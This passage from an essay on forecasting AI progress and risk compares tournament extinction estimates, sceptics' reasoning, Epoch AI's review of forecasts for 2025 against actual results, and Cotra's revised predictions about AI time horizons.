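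The tournament's superforecasters were somewhere between these two. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that this raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Expecting slow progress had therefore kept the superforecasters' figure low, and anyone among them who now expects AGI sooner should raise it. But the experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups made the same assumption, compared with nine times without it. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. (The survey did not ask specifically about extinction caused by AI, so it may overstate the rise.)

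The sceptics in the 2023 study relied even less on AI remaining weak. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Treating that outcome as certain would multiply their risk estimate by at most 1.11, from 0.12% to 0.13%. They gave other reasons for their low estimates, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the likelihood that people would develop good safeguards.

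Some sceptics still relied on events happening slowly. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group's median was 2045. A sceptic called James said he would see the risk very differently in later centuries, because it would take a long time to build AGI, for it to become misaligned, and for it to kill everyone. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2080, the later stages have 50 more years to happen before 2100. That gives James a reason to raise his risk estimate, but the reason doesn't apply to someone who trusts in safeguards.

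### When forecasters expect too much

People who expect rapid progress also make mistakes. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
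|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI's review argues that forecasters as a group have little reason to change their views after overestimating AI scores on a test of software problems. Their arguments were broadly sound, since companies were optimising for the test and scores often climb quickly towards the maximum, so the miss may have been chance. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 87% of the ranges for this test did, which supports the review's conclusion. For revenue only 58% did, so the group was too confident on that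 question and had more to learn from it.

Individuals may still need to change their minds, because they did not all hold the group's view. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Someone who forecast 95% on the software test, and whose early date depended on AI mastering such problems in 2025, should move the date later, but someone who forecast 80% need not. Some people also have late dates for reasons other than expecting low scores. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so high scores are only weak evidence against his view. People with early and late dates predicted the benchmarks about equally well. The AI Futures Project can turn its graded predictions into a new date only because its scenario links those predictions to a date.

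The low figure for public concern matters to sceptics too. A sceptic who trusts society to adapt can dismiss a surprising benchmark score, but if she expected public alarm to force companies to be careful, the near absence of alarm in 2025 was a reason to raise her estimate of the risk.

Even an experienced forecaster can find it hard to update related estimates after a surprise. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra reconsiders her January 2026 guess that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. But she kept her 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which other forecasters had told her was rather high.

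AI that could do all AI research without people would almost certainly have a time horizon above 40 hours. In January, Cotra gave full automation a 10% chance and horizons that long a 20% chance, which implied that full automation was about 50% likely if horizons grew that long. When she later came to expect horizons of over 100 hours, she kept her estimate at 10%, although her January figures implied a probability near 50%. She had good reasons not to go that high, since she thinks AI research also takes judgement and creativity that AI still lacks. But those reasons already applied in January, so by staying at 10% she in effect accepted that her original estimate had been too high.
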